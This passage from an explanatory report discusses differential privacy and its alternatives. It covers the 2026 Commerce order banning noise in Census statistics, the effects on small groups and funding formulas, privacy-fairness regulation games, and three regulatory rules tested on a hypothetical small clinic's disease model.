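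The Bureau argues that block counts were never meant to be used one at a time, and that the errors largely cancel when people combine blocks into larger areas. It can also point to bigger errors from undercounting. Its follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census missed a net 5.64% of American Indians living on reservations and 4.99% of Hispanic residents. Combining blocks does not reduce an undercount, because its errors are in the same direction.

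Funding formulas can turn small errors in a count into large errors in funding. Suppose a grant goes only to school districts with at least 10 poor children, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 5. A district with 12 poor children would lose the whole grant about a third of the time, and a district with 8 would qualify by mistake about as often. A district with 1,200 would be in no danger of losing it. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* finds that noise averages out if payments rise in proportion to a count, but that formulas with thresholds or ratios can systematically favour some places.

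*Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (Steed, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of privacy noise and existing data errors on federal funding for schools with poor pupils. Noise from a possible privacy mechanism misallocated some of the money, but much less than the existing errors, which particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups. The study also found that changes to the funding formula could reduce the unequal effects of both. An agency concerned about small districts could therefore help them by replacing a sharp threshold with a gradual one, whether or not it adds noise.

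### The ban of 2026

Opponents of differential privacy saw it as falsification. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a policy organisation, wrote in April 2026 that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction" (quoted in Columbia Gorge News). Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes a plan from the White House budget director, Russell Vought, to republish the 2020 results without differential privacy and without noncitizens.

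The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) took effect on 4 June. It bans "noise infusion", which means adding random values, from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The preferred alternative is coarsening, which means rounding, grouping or giving ranges. The agencies may suppress figures only as a last resort. The order makes accuracy a primary objective but leaves the legal duty of confidentiality in place.

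According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. It does not affect figures already published, including the 2020 results, and outside researchers working in the Bureau's secure data centres may still use other methods. The Bureau describes the change as positive, but acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and population groups.

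The order quickly disrupted the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of households. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote in September that the order had indefinitely delayed the survey's one-year results. As of 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) was working to release the five-year estimates in January 2027. The Bureau expects to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish moving the survey to permitted methods by 2029.

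Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that Bureau leaders told a statisticians' conference in August that they were not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) adds that officials conceded they would be unable to publish some data. Both can be true, because the Bureau can keep publishing a table but include fewer rows.

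### Noise compared with rounding and suppression

For a small group, the practical question is how noise compares with the permitted methods. Brookings' *What's the noise* cites experts who say that agencies may have to suppress or combine more figures if they don't add noise, so the alternative to noisy data is not perfect data.

Suppose 100 towns each have 23 members of a certain tribe. Laplace noise at ε = 0.28 gives each town's count a standard deviation of about 5. If a researcher adds up the counts, most of the noise cancels, and the total is centred on 2,300 with a standard deviation of about 50. If the agency instead rounds each count to the nearest 50, every published count is zero, and so is their sum. The agency could also publish a rounded total, but that would not help someone who needs to group the towns differently.

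Rounding also gives no differential privacy. A count of 24 is published as 0 and a count of 25 as 50, so someone who already knows of 24 members in a town can tell for certain whether there is another. Suppression can fail too. If a table hides the count of 23 but shows a total of 500 and 477 people in all other groups, a reader can recover the hidden count by subtraction, so the agency has to hide a second figure to protect the first.

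Coarse figures have one advantage over noisy ones, which is that readers can see when a number is rounded or missing but may take a noisy count of 31 as exact. This matters to a mayor who reads a single table, though an agency can also address the problem by publishing margins of error.

*Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), gives examples of who would lose detail. In Kansas alone, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. Schools that plan with counts for each year of age might get only five- or ten-year bands. North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026) also notes that the Census Bureau developed noise methods to publish more about smaller places and populations.

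APDU also mentions reports that officials have cited the order as a reason not to collect some demographic information in 2030. Leaving out this information would raise the conflict over group labels again, and more severely, because nobody can measure errors for a group that the census no longer records.

### The arguments for and against a requirement

The main argument for requiring differential privacy is that it replaces a supplier's promise of anonymity with a limit on what any attack can reveal about any record, including the unusual ones. Exposure has also done serious harm to minorities. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau gave the US Army small-area counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it to round them up for internment. (Those were counts of a group, which differential privacy would largely have preserved, so it would not have prevented this particular harm.)

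The argument against a uniform rule is that privacy methods reduce accuracy most for small groups and for organisations with few records. Such a rule could push small clinics to use a worse model or buy one trained on other providers' patients.

The guarantee is also hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot determine ε from a finished model or confirm it with attack tests. The inspector needs the training code, the settings and a record of every trial run. If a rule doesn't require these, or allows any ε, developers can comply by doing little more than labelling their models private.

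### Separate regulators for privacy and fairness

Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, model what happens when one regulator limits ε, another limits unfairness, and a company wants the most accurate model it can build. The company minimises

error + λₚCₚ × (ε above the limit) + λ_fC_f × (unfairness above the limit).

The regulators choose the penalty rates Cₚ and C_f. The weights λₚ and λ_f convert the penalties into equivalent error, based on how much the company cares about each penalty. For models that classify faces by sex, the researchers estimated λₚ at 0.01 and λ_f at 0.3. If Cₚ is 1, each unit of ε above the limit is then as bad for the company as one percentage point of error. If exceeding the limit by 4 raised accuracy by 5 points, the company would gain by breaking the rule. The privacy regulator would have to set Cₚ above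 1.25 to remove that gain.

In simulations without penalties, the company broke at least one of the two limits on all four datasets. When the company chose before the regulators rather than after them, its models were on average 5 percentage points more accurate and answered 5 percentage points more of the queries (they could decline to answer). The difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions rose by only 0.02, but ε rose by 4. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should announce their limits first.

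The simulation on handwritten digits is the most relevant to the disparate impact of privacy, because its fairness regulator limited that impact. As the company weakened privacy to gain accuracy, the disparity also fell below the fairness regulator's limit, but ε rose above the privacy regulator's limit. Two regulators who don't consult each other could give a clinic requirements that it can't meet at the same time.

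In the model, regulators are assumed to be able to estimate what is achievable by training their own models on similar data. This is realistic for photographs of faces but much less so for data on a rare disease. The simulations with faces also used demographic parity as the definition of fairness, which makes little sense for a diagnosis.

### Weighing a group's exposure against its benefit

In 2026, researchers proposed a measure that could combine the two regulators' concerns. Under their proposal, a group whose data are more exposed should get proportionally more benefit from the model. The measure divides the share of the group that receives a positive prediction by the group's overfitting gap, which is the model's accuracy on the group's training records minus its accuracy on new ones.

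In the private model from the example with invented figures, 22% of patients in both subgroups received a flag. Accuracy on new patients was 92% for A and 78% for B. If accuracy on training records were 94% for A and 88% for B, the gaps would be 2 and 10 points, and the measure would be 11 for A and 2.2 for B. Group B would be flagged at the same rate as A but have five times the exposure. Demographic parity does not detect this disadvantage. In tests on the Compas data using this measure, the protected group was both more exposed and less well served.

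It is reasonable to count exposure as a harm to the group, but both parts of the ratio are flawed. The numerator treats every positive prediction as a benefit, though more than half of the flags in B are false alarms. The denominator, the overfitting gap, is a poor measure of exposure because a model can be equally accurate on training records and new ones and still reveal membership through its higher confidence on the training records. Strong privacy also brings the gap close to zero for every group, which makes the ratio huge and meaningless. A regulator would learn more from two separate figures for each group: how much privacy training reduced the success of a strong attack, and how many more cases the model missed.

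### Three rules for one small clinic

Suppose a clinic with 2,000 patients trains a model to detect a disease. Forty belong to an immigrant community, and ten of them have the disease. Three other patients have an unusual form of it but belong to large groups. Some patients have five visits on record.

Under the first rule, the clinic must use a named method, such as DP-SGD. It could comply at ε = 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. Even if the rule set ε at 2, the clinic could apply it to single visits, and the guarantee for a patient with five visits would weaken to ε = 10. If the rule only named synthetic data, a generator without differential privacy would satisfy it and might expose the three unusual patients. None of these versions of the rule would require the clinic to check whether the model works for the community.

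The second rule limits measured leakage, for example by requiring an average attack AUC below 0.55. Even an attack that identifies the three unusual patients perfectly would barely raise the average over 2,000 patients, so the clinic would pass. The EDPB's version is stricter because it protects every person, but the clinic would have to test each record separately. A clinic could also lower its measured leakage by deleting unusual records, but the model would then learn even less about such patients.

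The third rule requires a guarantee for each patient at a fixed ε, and results for each subgroup. The clinic therefore cannot choose its own ε or apply the guarantee to each visit instead of each patient. This is also the only one of the three rules that makes the clinic check for unequal harm.

| Failure | Named method | Limit on average leakage | Guarantee plus subgroup results |
|---|---|---|---|
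| The clinic chooses ε = 50 | Missed | Found only if the attack is strong | Prevented |
| The three unusual patients are easy to detect | Missed | Missed | Limited by ε |
| The model misses most ill members of the community | Missed | Missed | Found only with enough test cases |
| The model misses the unusual form of the disease | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless someone labels it as a group |

The third row is a serious problem for a clinic of this size. If the clinic sets aside a fifth of its patients for testing, it can expect eight from the community, two of them ill. If the model finds one of the two, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 1% to 99%. Publishing that result would also reveal something about two identifiable people. Laplace noise at ε = 1 would protect them, but its standard deviation is 1.4 patients, and the test includes only two who are ill.

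More test cases would help. The clinic could collect them over several years, or a trusted body could gather them from many clinics. Gathering them from many clinics needs a legal basis for sharing, which Article 4a does not provide. Until there are more cases, the accurate entry for the community in the clinic's report would be "too few cases to tell". A regulator who adopts the third rule has to decide beforehand whether a clinic may use its model on a group with that entry.
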